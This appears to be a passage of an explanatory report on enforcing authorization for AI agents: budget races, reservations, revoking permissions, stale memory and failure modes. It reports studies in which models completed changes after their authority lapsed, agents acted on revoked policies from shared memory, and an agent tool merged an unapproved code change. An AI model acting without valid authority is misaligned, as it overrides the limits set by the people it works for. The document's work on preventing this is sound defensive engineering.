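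MasuGate's basic mode keeps the rule separate but locks only what the rule concerns:

1. It works out which scopes the policy check and the payment touch. Here, that is `team-budget:purchasing`.
2. It locks those scopes.
3. It looks up the spending and evaluates the policy.
4. If the policy allows the payment, it records the payment and the new total, and then it releases the lock.

Agent 2 waits at step 2 and then receives a refusal. The marketing team's payment uses a different scope and goes ahead at once.

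This mode releases the lock while a manager decides, then checks the budget again after the manager answers. By then, agent 2 may have spent the last credit, making the manager's approval stale. In that case, the second check prevents an overspend but wastes the manager's work.

A hold avoids this by keeping the scope closed until the manager answers, so every payment from the team's budget waits, including Agent 2's. A reservation sets aside only the 1 credit. Agent 2's check then shows 9 credits spent and 1 reserved, so the payment is refused immediately. That refusal satisfies the formal definition only if the policy state treats reserved credits as unavailable, which MasuGate's contracts require.

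The choice between a hold and a reservation should depend partly on how often managers reject payments. If the manager rejects agent 1's payment, a reservation returns the credit, but agent 2 has already been refused. Under a hold, agent 2's payment would still be waiting and could now go ahead. Reservations also need an expiry time, because otherwise several unreviewed proposals from one agent could tie up the whole budget.

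Some facts don't suit either method. A supplier's good reputation can't be set aside the way a credit can, and nobody should have to wait for a pending payment before adding a supplier to the fraud list. MasuGate's contracts mark such facts to be checked again when the payment takes effect, so an approved payment can still fail even if its money has been reserved.

### Tests on a shared budget

In a larger test of the race, Peng and Wu ran 256 competing transfers against a budget with room for 50, and repeated this with five random seeds. On average, a direct check without coordination let through 79.4 transfers, and a setup that sent the spending figure to Cedar let through 80.8. The global lock, the hand-written transaction and both MasuGate modes let through exactly 50 every time.

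Cedar evaluated the rules correctly for the figures it received. The overspending of about 60% arose because Peng and Wu deliberately chose an integration that left the gap open. The result shows how large the error can become when many requests arrive together. It also shows that the coordinated versions work as the theory predicts.

Coordination with scopes also added fairly little overhead. In a second test, 32 clients made 512 transfers spread over 16 scopes. When nothing slow happened between the check and the payment, the global lock was slightly faster, at about 102 transfers a second against 89 for MasuGate's basic mode. With 10 milliseconds of work there, the global lock fell to 53 and MasuGate to 86. The hand-written transaction reached about 93, so keeping the policy separate reduced throughput by roughly 7%. Reservations reached only about 64, because they require extra bookkeeping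 that was of no use in a test without pending approvals.

### Tests with a slow approval

A further test covered the case for which reservations exist. One transfer waited for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competitor for the same budget arrived:

| Method | Unrelated transfers completed during the wait | The competitor | The pending transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock held throughout | 0 of 16 | waits | goes through |
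| Global lock released, then a new check | 16 of 16 | goes through | refused |
| Scoped check, then a new check | 16 of 16 | goes through | refused |
| Scoped hold | 16 of 16 | waits about 1 second, then refused | goes through |
| Reservation | 16 of 16 | refused at once | goes through |

Peng and Wu then ran a larger version in which 64 clients worked for up to 64 teams, 10% of transfers needed approval and each approval took one second. Both methods that relied on a new check invalidated every pending approval, while holds and reservations preserved them all. The losses were total because the test was designed so that competitors used up the capacity behind each pending transfer. A company with spare budget would lose far fewer approvals.

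Preserving approvals reduced the amount of other work that the system could do. The table gives the share of unrelated transfers that finished within the one-second wait:

| Method | 8 teams | 16 teams | 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock held throughout | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scoped check, then a new check | 100% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| Scoped hold | 100% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| Reservation | 100% | 56.2% | 12.4% |

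Progress declined as the number of teams grew, although one might expect having more teams to reduce conflicts. Peng and Wu attribute the decline to queues and database overhead in their prototype while many approvals were outstanding. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the percentages, which a better implementation might improve considerably. Real reviews also take minutes rather than the one second used here, so a hold would block a team's other payments for much longer.

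### The procurement test

The last of Peng and Wu's tests resembles a company's actual use of agents. Each of 256 workflows chose an item, checked the budget, stock and approval rules, waited to simulate thinking or human review, and then placed an order. The test compared MasuGate with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and with Omnigent, another tool for governing agents, whose policies can allow an action, deny it or ask a person. The figures are averages over five runs, except in the last row, which gives the worst run:

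| | Agent Governance Toolkit | Omnigent | MasuGate, new check | MasuGate, reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders placed | 71.6 | 107.6 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| Valid orders | 59.0 | 66.2 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| Orders based on stale state | 12.6 | 41.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Approvals still valid at the end | 11.6 of 14.2 | 1.6 of 20.8 | 4.4 of 4.4 | 13.8 of 13.8 |
| Users, teams and items over a limit | 0, 1, 1 | 8, 8, 1 | none | none |

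Microsoft's toolkit never exceeded the daily limit on what each user's agents could cost. Its built-in cost guard checks and charges that budget in one step, before the delay, which is close to a reservation. The toolkit did exceed the limits on team budgets and stock, which went through its policy engine and had no such protection. With Omnigent, all eight teams exceeded their budgets in the worst run.

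These results describe particular integrations more than the products. Peng and Wu chose both configurations and placed the decisions on team budgets and stock before the database writes, leaving the interval between them unprotected. They acknowledge that the validity of such decisions depends on how a company connects the tool to its database. A careful developer could put either tool's decision inside a transaction. The workload was also scripted, with no live language model, and it sent half of the workflows to heavily used teams and items. Live agents might collide less often, or more often if they retried after refusals.

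MasuGate's two modes placed the same number of orders, but the row on approvals shows that only 4.4 of them involved an approval under the new check, compared with 13.8 under reservations. Peng and Wu do not explain the gap. The most likely reason is that orders without a review finished sooner and used up the capacity, so orders delayed by review failed their new check. If so, a company that relied on new checks would favour unreviewed orders over reviewed ones.

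### Changes that matter and changes that don't

A simple way to detect stale state is to give each record a version number and refuse an action if the number has changed since the check. Zheng, Long and Yao (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, explain why this also refuses actions that are still safe. In their example, an agent has read that a data snapshot is validated and ready for release. A routine audit note then raises the version number without affecting the snapshot's fitness for release. A failed validation would also raise the number, but it would make the snapshot unfit. A version check stops the release in both cases, while evaluating the release conditions at the moment of release stops it only after the failed validation.

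The same applies to the budget. If the team's spending rises from 5 to 6 credits while a payment of 1 credit is pending, the earlier check is out of date but the payment still fits the budget. A gate that applies the rule again will allow the payment, while one that compares version numbers will reject it.

Version checks can also allow actions that should be blocked. In Santos-Grueiro (2026), *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, a file passes a version check because nobody has edited it, although its owner has since withdrawn approval to publish it. Even when each fact is current, the facts together may not justify an action. Suppose a manager approves an invoice and the supplier then sends a corrected version. The manager approves the correction, notices a mistake and cancels that second approval, but forgets to cancel the first. If the gate checks separately whether a live approval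 exists and whether some approval names the current version, both checks pass, even though no live approval covers the corrected invoice. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to require that all the evidence for a payment belong to the same approval.

This is harder to check when one service stores the approvals and another makes the payments, because the two cannot share a transaction. CommitGate, the system that Santos-Grueiro built, has the approval service issue a permit for one exact payment, which expires after a short time and works only once. The payment service uses up the permit in the same transaction that records the payment. If the permit lasts for a time $\tau$ and neither clock is off by more than $\epsilon$, the decision is at most

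$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

old when the payment takes effect. With a permit of 30 seconds and clocks accurate to within one second, that is 32 seconds. The method limits staleness without eliminating it, since a change on the approval side during those 32 seconds would come too late. A shorter lifetime reduces the risk but causes more permits to expire unused when the network is slow.

### Whether agents notice by themselves

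An attentive agent could in principle look for changes before it acts, which would make some of this machinery less urgent. Santos-Grueiro tested this with live models on 18 tasks. The prompt told each agent to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through the task, one of these changed. In some runs the agent received no signal, in others it received a notice, and in others it had a tool for looking up the current status. The table counts the runs, out of 36, in which the agent completed the change without valid authority:

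| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs.)

The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, so when they failed without one, it was mostly because they hadn't checked the status tool, not because they disregarded the rule. Only GPT-5.6 Sol used the tool consistently, in 34 of 36 runs after the change. A company should therefore send its agents notices, which also help them plan around a change.

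But notices can't replace a check at the moment of payment. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the agent had issued the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it. The budget race also leaves no time for a notice. Some agent software gives the model no chance to reconsider. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands toolkit for coding agents run an approved call without rereading the approval or any outside facts.

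### How Google handles stale access lists

Stale state is an old problem for services that keep copies of their data around the world. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores and checks permissions for Google services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. At the time, the system held more than two trillion permission records, with copies in over 30 locations. A change takes a few seconds to reach every copy, and until then some servers work from old data.

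A short delay in applying a policy change is often harmless, but ignoring the order of events can be serious. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add confidential text. A server with an old copy of the list would show Bob that text. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. Always checking the latest list would prevent it, but that requires slow exchanges between continents and makes every check depend on those connections.

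Zanzibar instead uses a token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp:

1. When Charlie saves the text, Drive asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar checks the latest access list and returns a zookie with the current time.
2. Drive stores the zookie with the new text.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, Drive sends the zookie with its request.
4. Zanzibar answers from any copy of the access list that is at least as recent as the zookie.

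Alice's change came before Charlie's, so every copy that is recent enough includes it, and Bob gets no access. This relies on Spanner, Google's global database, to assign timestamps in the true order of events. Most documents haven't changed in the past few seconds, so a nearby copy is usually recent enough. Checks with a zookie older than ten seconds were about a hundred times as common as those with a newer one, and the older group's median time was about 3 milliseconds.

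A company could likewise store such a token whenever a supplier's bank details changed, so that a later payment check could not combine the new details with an older list of approved suppliers.

But a token would not prevent the budget race. It guarantees that a check uses sufficiently recent data, and both purchasing agents' checks already used current data. The overspend came from what happened between the checks and the payments. Pang and colleagues explicitly let a service check a user's permission to edit outside the transaction that saves the edit. That is reasonable for access lists because one person's edit doesn't use up another's permission, but each payment uses up part of the budget.

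### Rules that have changed

The rules can also go out of date. In one of the security advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected, the personal assistant OpenClaw ran a queued action after its owner had tightened the policy that originally allowed it.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested teams of two, four or eight agents whose policy changed from allow to deny, or the reverse, during the task. There were 240 evaluations for each method, and the new policy allowed the action in 120 of them:

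| Method | Actions that broke the current policy | Permitted actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Use the policy as first read | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Read the policy again before proposing an action | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Read it again, then check the proposal's version details | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

Each test reversed the old policy, so the old policy always gave the wrong answer. The 50% violation rate therefore doesn't show how often policy changes cause trouble in practice. The other two rows give a more useful comparison. The extra check stopped the one remaining violation, but it also refused 37 permitted actions. It required a proposal to identify the current policy version and its own sources correctly, and many of the agents' proposals didn't.

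In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, the gate refused outdated proposals, explained the mismatch and gave the agent one chance to correct it. The agents tried every time, but none of the 120 permitted actions went through. Agents that read the current policy before proposing an action completed all 120. Refusing stale proposals is therefore not enough, and it seems better to give agents the current rules at the start than to rely on them to correct a refused proposal. The gate should also fill in version numbers from its own records, so that an agent's copying error doesn't block a legitimate payment.

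A different fault can appear when several servers evaluate parts of the same policy. Suppose a company moves its spending cap from the finance file to the purchasing file. If one server already has the new finance file and another still has the old purchasing file, neither file contains the cap, so no cap applies. Zanzibar avoids such mixtures by choosing one point in time for each request and having every server use the rules as they stood then, though these may be slightly out of date.

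Peng and Wu's theorem treats the policies as fixed. A company could extend the method by giving the set of rules its own scope, which every payment reads and every policy change writes. A new rule would then never take effect in the middle of a payment. All payments would share that scope, so its lock should let many payments read it at once and block them only during a policy change, which is presumably rare.

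### Payments outside the transaction

All these methods work only if the action and the policy state can change together. A real payment runs on the bank's computers, and the bank won't take part in the company's database transaction. If the company pays first and then records the spending, a crash in between leaves the total too low. If it records the spending first, a crash may leave a record of a payment that never happened. Keeping the transaction open while calling the bank doesn't help much, because the company's database can undo its own changes but not the bank's, and the lock would last until the bank replied.

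Peng and Wu sketch an alternative, which they leave to future work to design in full and test. The policy layer first reserves the credit. In the same transaction, it writes a durable intent, a record of exactly what it is about to do, which survives a crash. Then it calls the bank with an idempotency key, so that the bank can recognise a retry. What happens next depends on the answer:

| Event | What the policy layer does |
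|---|---|
| The bank confirms the payment | Counts the reserved credit as spent |
| The bank rejects the payment | Releases the credit |
| The policy layer crashes before or during the call | Finds the intent after restarting and calls again with the same key |
| The bank pays but its reply gets lost | Calls again with the same key and receives the original result |
| The bank doesn't respond for hours | Keeps the credit blocked and alerts a person |

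Without the intent, the policy layer would have no record after a crash that there was anything to repeat. The budget stays safe in every row because other payments cannot use the credit until the outcome is known.

Lost replies are especially troublesome with agents. Zheng and colleagues point out that a response can time out after the change has already gone through. An agent that receives only an error may reasonably retry by writing a new tool call. If the enforcement point gives this call a new key, the bank will treat it as a separate payment. The enforcement point should therefore derive the key from something that stays the same across attempts, such as the invoice number, and check for an unfinished intent for that invoice before creating another.

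The protection also depends on how long the bank stores its keys. If it deletes them after a day, a retry two days later would make the payment again, so once the keys are deleted, the policy layer should check the payment's status instead of repeating the call.

A durable intent also cannot keep facts other than the budget from changing while the request is on its way. If the security department adds the supplier to the fraud list one second after the request has left, the reserved credit does not stop the payment. The policy layer should therefore check such facts just before it sends the request, when it can still stop the payment. Some services can neither recognise a repeated request nor report whether an earlier one succeeded. If a call to one of them times out, the company has to risk either acting twice or not acting at all. It should usually wait to retry a payment until a person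 has checked whether the first attempt succeeded, but it can resend a reminder to a supplier because a duplicate does little harm.

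## Withdrawing permission from agents that are already working

Suppose that at 14:00 a manager sees one of the purchasing agents paying suspicious invoices and withdraws its permission to pay. The revocation takes effect at once only if the system checks the manager's current decision before making each payment. Many systems store permissions in several places to save time, and those copies can remain in use after the manager's order. The agent may hold a token, a signed statement of its permission that the payment service can verify without contacting the issuer. A gateway may have saved an earlier "allow" to avoid asking the decision point again. The agent may have passed a narrower permission to a helper agent. A payment that the policy layer approved at 13:58 may still be waiting in a queue.

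*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) applies a version check to queued work. The version number changes only when the agent's authority changes. In one example, a trading agent's order is approved under version 41 and enters a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42, so an enforcement point refuses the order when it leaves the queue. A system that reacted only to policy edits would have let the order through, because nobody had edited a policy. Shajari tested the design only with a simulated broker, and a real one may leave the usual gap between the last check and the order taking effect.

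### How many calls get through after a withdrawal

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares four ways of ending a permission by the number of unauthorized calls that can follow the withdrawal. Let $v$ be the number of calls that the agent makes per time unit. In the main scenario, a single agent makes 100 calls per unit and loses its permission at time 0:

| How the permission ends | Bound on unauthorized calls | Result in the simulation |
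|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice, which takes $d$ units to arrive | $v \cdot d$ | 100 × 5 = 500 |
| A check every $c$ units, with a network delay of $d$ | $v \cdot (d + c)$ | 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400 |
| Expiry after a lifetime of $T$ units | $v \cdot T$ | 100 × 60 = 6,000 |
| Expiry after $n$ uses | $n$ | 50 |

The first three bounds grow with the agent's speed. A person who makes one request per second can do little in a minute, but a fast agent can make thousands of calls. The use budget is the same at any speed. Once the agent has made 50 calls, which a faster agent does sooner, it has to ask for a new permission, and the service that issues permissions rejects the request.

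These figures come from a simulation and mostly confirm the arithmetic. All ten runs gave identical results because nothing in this scenario was random. The exact match for the periodic check depends on a network delay of 1 unit, but the scenario's stated delay of 5 would give 2,800 calls.

Parakhin calls the periodic check "check-on-use", but a check at each use is much stricter. If the enforcement point checks the current permission before every call, the only unauthorized calls are those that have passed the check but not yet taken effect when permission is withdrawn. With a gap of 0.1 units between check and effect, about 10 calls are unauthorized at the speed used here. Every call requires an extra exchange of messages, and the agent can't work when the permission service doesn't respond.

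Immediate notice works only if it arrives. If a gateway is offline when the manager withdraws the permission, the sender has to keep waiting or accept that the gateway may still allow payments. The permission therefore also needs an expiry time, so that a lost message delays its end but doesn't prevent it.

Parakhin also reports that a use budget reduced unauthorized calls by a factor of 184 in a scenario where the agent suddenly began behaving strangely, but the comparison was with a permission that could never expire, because it had a lifetime of 3,000 units in a simulation of 300. In the same scenario, a check every 10 units did slightly better than the budget, averaging 10.8 unauthorized calls against 16.0.

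### The use budget on fast and slow agents

Parakhin puts the overhead of a 50-use budget at 2%, because one call in 50 needs a renewal. A fast agent can lose a much larger share of its time. An agent that makes 100 calls per unit of time uses up its budget in half a unit. If the renewal then takes a full unit, the agent completes 50 calls every 1.5 units, or about 33 per unit instead of 100. It could renew early to avoid the wait, but it would briefly hold the rest of the old budget as well as a new one, which would raise the bound.

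A slow agent, by contrast, can keep a usable permission long after it has been withdrawn. Suppose a purchasing agent can make 50 payments before its permission must be renewed, and it makes five each working day. If the manager withdraws the permission just after a renewal, it remains usable for ten working days. An agent that makes no payments would keep it indefinitely. The limit of 50 still holds, but somebody who steals the unused permission a month later could make all 50 in one afternoon.

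The remedy is to end the permission after $n$ uses or $T$ time units, whichever comes first:

$$\text{unauthorized calls} \le \min(n,\ v \cdot T).$$

With a budget of 50 and a lifetime of 60 units, the fast agent in the simulation can make at most 50 unauthorized calls. A lifetime of one hour usually gives the purchasing agent time for at most one payment.

The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm. Parakhin points out that a compromised agent could use its remaining calls for whatever does the most damage. For payments, it makes more sense to limit the amount spent, for example by issuing a permission to spend up to 3 credits within the next hour.

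A limit on uses also requires a counter. In Parakhin's model, the agent's counter always works, but a policy layer that treats agents as untrusted has to keep the counter in the enforcement point. If several gateways accept the same permission, they need to share a counter or each take a fixed share of the budget. Otherwise, each gateway would allow the full 50 calls.

### Signals between services

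Immediately telling services that an agent has lost its permission is fairly simple within one company. It is harder when the agent has open sessions with a bank, a travel agency and a cloud provider, each with its own login system. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, publishes the Shared Signals Framework for this purpose. When a service records a change, it sends a signed message to the services subscribed to its events, which can receive messages as they are sent or collect them at intervals.

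The framework defines how messages travel, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines what some of them mean. Different types of event report, for example, that a session has ended, that a credential has changed or that a device no longer meets security requirements. The receiving service decides how to respond. A signal is therefore a notice in the sense of the table above, and the same bound applies. If the bank collects its messages every 30 seconds and the agent makes 100 calls a second, up to 3,000 calls can get through before the bank reads the message.

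Adoption for agents appears to be at an early stage. The event types suit an employee's login better than a team of agents. If a message identifies only the employee an agent works for, the bank can't end the agent's session without also ending the employee's. Parakhin quotes a 2025 OpenID Foundation paper on agent identity that describes revocation across some chains of delegation as "largely unsolved", and lists several proposed identity standards for agents that still need detailed work before a revocation system could use them.

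### Permissions that agents have passed on

Permission is harder to withdraw when an agent can delegate it without contacting the issuer. With some kinds of token, the holder can add a restriction, such as "only payments below 2 credits", and give the restricted copy to a helper. The issuer may not know that this copy exists, so it can't notify the helper of a withdrawal. An expiry time in the original still limits the copy, because the holder can add restrictions but not remove them. The payment service can also reject the copy after a withdrawal if it looks up the original permission as well as the copy.

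Use budgets need more care because Parakhin's bound applies separately to each capability, meaning each permission that an agent holds. If an agent with a budget of 50 starts three helpers and each receives its own budget of 50, up to 200 calls can follow a withdrawal. To keep the total at 50, the agent would have to give each helper part of its own budget, for instance 10 uses each, leaving 20 for itself.

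Parakhin simulated a chain of three delegations in which each agent had an even chance of acting in any time unit. The manager's equivalent withdrew the permission at time 100:

| Strategy | Average unauthorized calls | Longest time an agent kept its permission |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, after 10 units | 14.9 | 10 units |
| Expiry after 120 units | 29.9 | 20 units |
| Check every 40 units | 35.3 | 23 units |
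| Expiry after 60 uses | 32.3 | 37 units |

The use budget did no better than expiry by time, and agents kept their permissions longest under it. Both figures are low because the withdrawal came when the timed permissions had only 20 units left and an average agent would already have used about 50 of its 60 uses. If the withdrawal had come just after a renewal, three agents could have made about 180 unauthorized calls under either strategy, so the choice between the two matters less for slow agents than it did for the fast one.

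Cutting off every agent further down the chain can also stop work that is still permitted. Suppose a helper agent works for both the purchasing and marketing teams, with separate permission from each. If the company stops the helper when purchasing loses its permission, marketing's work stops too. But if the company lets the helper continue, the helper might finish purchasing's orders using marketing's permission.

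Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, solve this by recording which permission each piece of work actually relies on. Work that relies on the withdrawn permission may continue only if another current permission is sufficient by itself. The system must then reauthorize exactly the same remaining work under the other permission in a single step. If an order needed the consent of both teams, marketing's consent alone isn't enough, so the order can't continue.

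### Proving that nothing is left to run

Even if no agent can start anything new, some of the work may already have left the agents. The signs by which a company usually judges that a task has stopped don't rule this out:

| What the company observes | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The agent's process has ended | A scheduled job or a helper continues the work |
| A task service has acknowledged a cancellation | The task finishes anyway, because the service promised only to try |
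| The issuer has revoked the agent's token | An order that a provider accepted earlier goes through without another look at the token |
| Two providers each report that nothing is pending | A message on its way from one to the other starts new work |

Zhu and Wang define a stronger condition, root-scoped quiescence, under which a withdrawn permission can no longer cause any new action at the registered providers. Other work may continue, and earlier actions remain in effect. Their protocol establishes this condition in five steps:

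1. A central ledger retires the current version of the permission, so nobody can issue or delegate anything further under it. The ledger also fixes a list of all providers and of all messages already on their way between them.
2. Each provider installs a fence, a rule at the point where actions take effect that refuses anything relying on the retired version.
3. Each provider lists the remaining work under that version. It ends the work, moves it to another valid permission or issues a receipt for an action that it accepted before the fence.
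4. The system matches every message on the list with one outcome: accepted, refused or expired.
5. A verifier combines the reports and returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate".

Under the protocol, some actions can still go through after permission is withdrawn. If the ledger retires the permission at 14:00:00 and the bank installs its fence at 14:00:05, a queued payment can still go through at 14:00:03. The bank then has to issue a receipt, so the company knows about the payment. The answer is "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, and waiting, however long, doesn't change it to "quiescent".

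Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never wrongly reports quiescence if its assumptions hold, but those assumptions are demanding for providers. A provider must put every action and its own fence into one reliable order, list all work that depends on the permission, and keep its fence after a crash. The company must also have registered every route by which an action could take effect. If a provider offers neither a fence nor a trustworthy way to query its remaining work, the result is indeterminate, possibly permanently. Many ordinary suppliers and banks would probably offer neither.

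The tests used 17 scripted cases on a local system, without any real provider. The scheduled action went ahead in both cases where the controller only cancelled the task, and in the one case where the ledger retired the permission but no fence existed. With a fence, the system refused the action in all four cases, including one after a restart and one in which a second program had started with old data. These results show that the fence is the part that stops late actions, but they provide no evidence that existing services can supply one.

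### Requests that a provider has already admitted

*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what happens inside real systems after a permission is withdrawn. It separates two claims a provider might make, that nobody can use the permission for a new request and that no request admitted earlier can still cause a forbidden effect. A company that withdraws an agent's permission usually wants both to be true, but the provider's confirmation may cover only the first claim, or neither.

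To test this, Santos-Grueiro paused a piece of work after its permission check, changed the permission or the system's state, waited for the usual sign of success and then released the work. Three of the systems were Kafka, which stores streams of messages across several servers, Kubernetes, which runs applications on groups of machines, and NATS, which passes messages between programs:

| System | Sign of success | Late effect | With a remedy |
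|---|---|---|---|
| Kafka | Kafka confirmed that it had deleted the permission | An old request still wrote its data, 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Kubernetes | New requests failed for lack of permission | An earlier request still created its object, 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| NATS | The system showed no stored or pending messages | A program that had already received a message still published its result, 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

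The permitted work in these tests still finished with the remedies in place. The failure rate reached 100% because the tests paused work at exactly the vulnerable point, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen in normal operation. The systems also followed their documented rules. The mistake is to assume that a report about one part of a system covers everything that depends on it.

In Kafka, a request that passed its permission check before a withdrawal could still write its data after every server had applied the withdrawal. This is easy to miss, and Santos-Grueiro first assumed that the withdrawal was complete at that point. The remedy records the version of the permission under which each request passed its check and tracks the request until its write is finished. A withdrawal closes that version to new requests and waits for the old ones to finish, while requests that rely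 on other permissions continue.

This fence reduced throughput by 19% with 32 simultaneous writers and by 15% with 128, though the measurements varied widely. Once the servers' status reports were up to date, a withdrawal completed in a median of 19 milliseconds. The claim covers one user, one topic (a named stream of messages), simple writes and a fixed set of servers, and does not cover network failures.

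For Kubernetes, a second permission check shortly before storage was enough in the tests, although a small gap remains because the check and the storage are separate steps. For NATS, the system had to wait for the receiving program to finish before confirming the withdrawal. One stuck request can delay that confirmation indefinitely, in which case the company should treat the withdrawal as incomplete, as Zhu and Wang's verifier would.

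Santos-Grueiro's method requires less of providers than Zhu and Wang's protocol because it doesn't need certificates in a common format. It does need access to a control at the last point where somebody can still prevent the effect, and evidence of how the provider works internally, which can come from documentation, source code or controlled tests. In a check of eight operations, the method returned "unsupported" for seven because they lacked the necessary evidence.

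Agents may have even less control than the provider offers, because they often use simplified tools. Santos-Grueiro checked one important control in each of 20 operations. The providers' ordinary programming libraries kept the control in all 20, but the agent tools kept it unchanged in only 11. GitHub, for example, can merge a code change on the condition that nobody has altered it since the review. The tested version of GitHub's official tool for agents had no field for that condition, and in a controlled run it merged a version that nobody had approved.

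### Revoked facts in a shared memory

Revoking a permission doesn't remove what an agent learned while using it. Many agents keep facts in long-term memory, and some memory systems mark outdated facts as invalid instead of deleting them, so that auditors can still see them. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether agents still act on such facts. They stored an old policy that permitted something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, and a newer policy that prohibited it. They then asked an agent a routine question and let it choose between a safe and an unsafe action.

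Two of the tested configurations, the memory system Graphiti with its default settings and the memory system mem0 with its standard filter switched off, returned the revoked policy and ranked it above its replacement every time. Agents chose the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43%. The memory systems recorded which policy was invalid, but the agents received only the text of the two policies, so telling them to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37%. A filter that removed revoked facts before the agent read them reduced the rate to zero.

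A further experiment used Graphiti as a shared memory for three agents. One acted on a request and recorded its decision, a reviewer independently determined which action the policy required, and a third planned the next task. Across nine scenarios, nine models and ten repetitions, the acting agent chose the unsafe action in 354 of 810 runs. In 341 of those, the reviewer chose it too. It had queried the memory separately but received the same revoked policy. When Shen and colleagues applied the status filter to every agent's reads, none of the three chose the unsafe action in any of the 810 runs.

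The filter has to be in place before any agent acts on a revoked policy. In another test, an agent that had acted on the revoked policy stored its decision as a new, valid record. The filter then removed the old policy but not the decision based on it, and the next agent chose the unsafe action in 255 of 356 runs. Graphiti's normal process for adding information rejected most such records, so the next agent chose the unsafe action in only 27 of 358 runs.

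All the scenarios placed a permissive old rule next to a stricter new one, and the rate of unsafe actions varied greatly between scenarios. Agents chose the unsafe action in 81% of trials when their instructions had no rule against it, but in 13% when they had one, although the two groups also differed in other ways. A company that withdraws a policy should therefore filter every memory read by the record's status and look for later records based on the old policy. It still needs a check that can block the action itself, because the revoked text may be in an agent's current conversation, where a memory filter can't remove it.

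## What to do when the policy service cannot be reached

A check that can block any action will also block permitted ones if it stops responding. Suppose that a task needs 50 successive checks, that the decision point answers 99.9% of the time, and that the enforcement point refuses an action whenever it gets no answer. If failures are independent and nobody retries, the share of tasks that finish is

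$$0.999^{50} \approx 0.951.$$

About 5% of tasks fail because the policy service cannot be reached, not because they break a rule. If each check also depends on a spending database and an approval service, each as reliable as the policy service, about 14% of tasks fail.

If failures were independent, a single retry would nearly solve the problem. Both attempts would fail only once in a million checks, and 99.995% of tasks would finish. But an availability of 99.9% can also mean one 43-minute outage a month. It would interrupt only about 0.12% of ten-minute tasks, but it would stop every agent at once. Retrying after a few seconds would not help.

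### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | Purchasing example | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| The decision point is down | The server that evaluates the rules has crashed | The rules and spending records are intact, so another server could use them |
| Data are missing or too old | The decision point answers, but its latest spending figure is an hour old | Rules that don't need the figure, such as a cap on single payments |
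| The network is partitioned | Each agent can reach a decision point, but the two decision points can't reach each other | Everything, but separately on each side |
| An obligation can't be carried out | The decision is to allow the payment and confirm it, but the finance office's system is down | The decision itself |

An enforcement point often can't distinguish a crashed decision point from a network partition, because its request gets no reply in either case. Starting a second decision point is a good response to a crash, but in a partition the first one may still be approving payments on the other side.

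The response to an obligation that can't be carried out depends on its deadline. If the finance office must receive a confirmation within an hour, a 20-minute outage does no harm as long as the enforcement point has stored the obligation where a restart can't erase it. The payment has to wait if the obligation must be carried out first.

### Failing closed and failing open

An enforcement point fails closed if it refuses an action when it can't get a decision, and fails open if it permits the action.

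The best argument for failing closed is that if a policy layer fails open, anyone who can overload the decision point can switch off the rules. Agents also act quickly. The 30 agents in the earlier example, at 40 actions an hour each, would carry out about 860 unchecked actions during 43 minutes of downtime, and some of them would be irreversible.

The case for failing open is that most actions are harmless. If one action in 1,000 breaks a rule, 860 actions attempted during an outage would include about one violation, and failing closed would block some 859 permitted actions to prevent it. On these figures, failing open does less harm unless a violation is about 1,000 times as harmful as a needless refusal. A wrongly sent reminder is not that harmful, but a fraudulent payment may well be. The figure of one in 1,000 also no longer applies if an attacker caused the outage.

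In an emergency, refusing a request can be more dangerous than allowing it. If an agent monitoring a factory detects a gas leak and asks for permission to close a valve, a rule that fails closed would leave the valve open. Refusal can also leave a task half finished if, for example, an agent has cancelled an order with one supplier and can't place the replacement. A single default for a whole company therefore makes little sense. The factory could let its agent close the valve without asking, but require a decision before the agent reopens it.

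Widely used infrastructure mostly fails closed by default. Envoy, a proxy used in many service meshes, can have an external service authorize each request. According to Envoy's documentation, it waits 200 milliseconds for an answer by default, and it rejects the request if it can't reach the service or receives a server error. If the operator turns on `failure_mode_allow`, Envoy lets the request through in those cases.

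Kubernetes can have an outside program, called an admission webhook, check or modify each change to a cluster. The documentation gives `Fail` as the default, so Kubernetes rejects the change if the webhook returns an error or takes longer than ten seconds. An earlier beta version ignored such failures by default. The documentation still advises operators to let webhooks that modify requests fail open and to check the resulting objects afterwards. It also warns that a webhook running inside the cluster can be unable to restart after a crash if it has to approve the creation of its own replacement. A company whose agents maintain its servers could have the same problem if the agents needed the decision point's approval to restart it.

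### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

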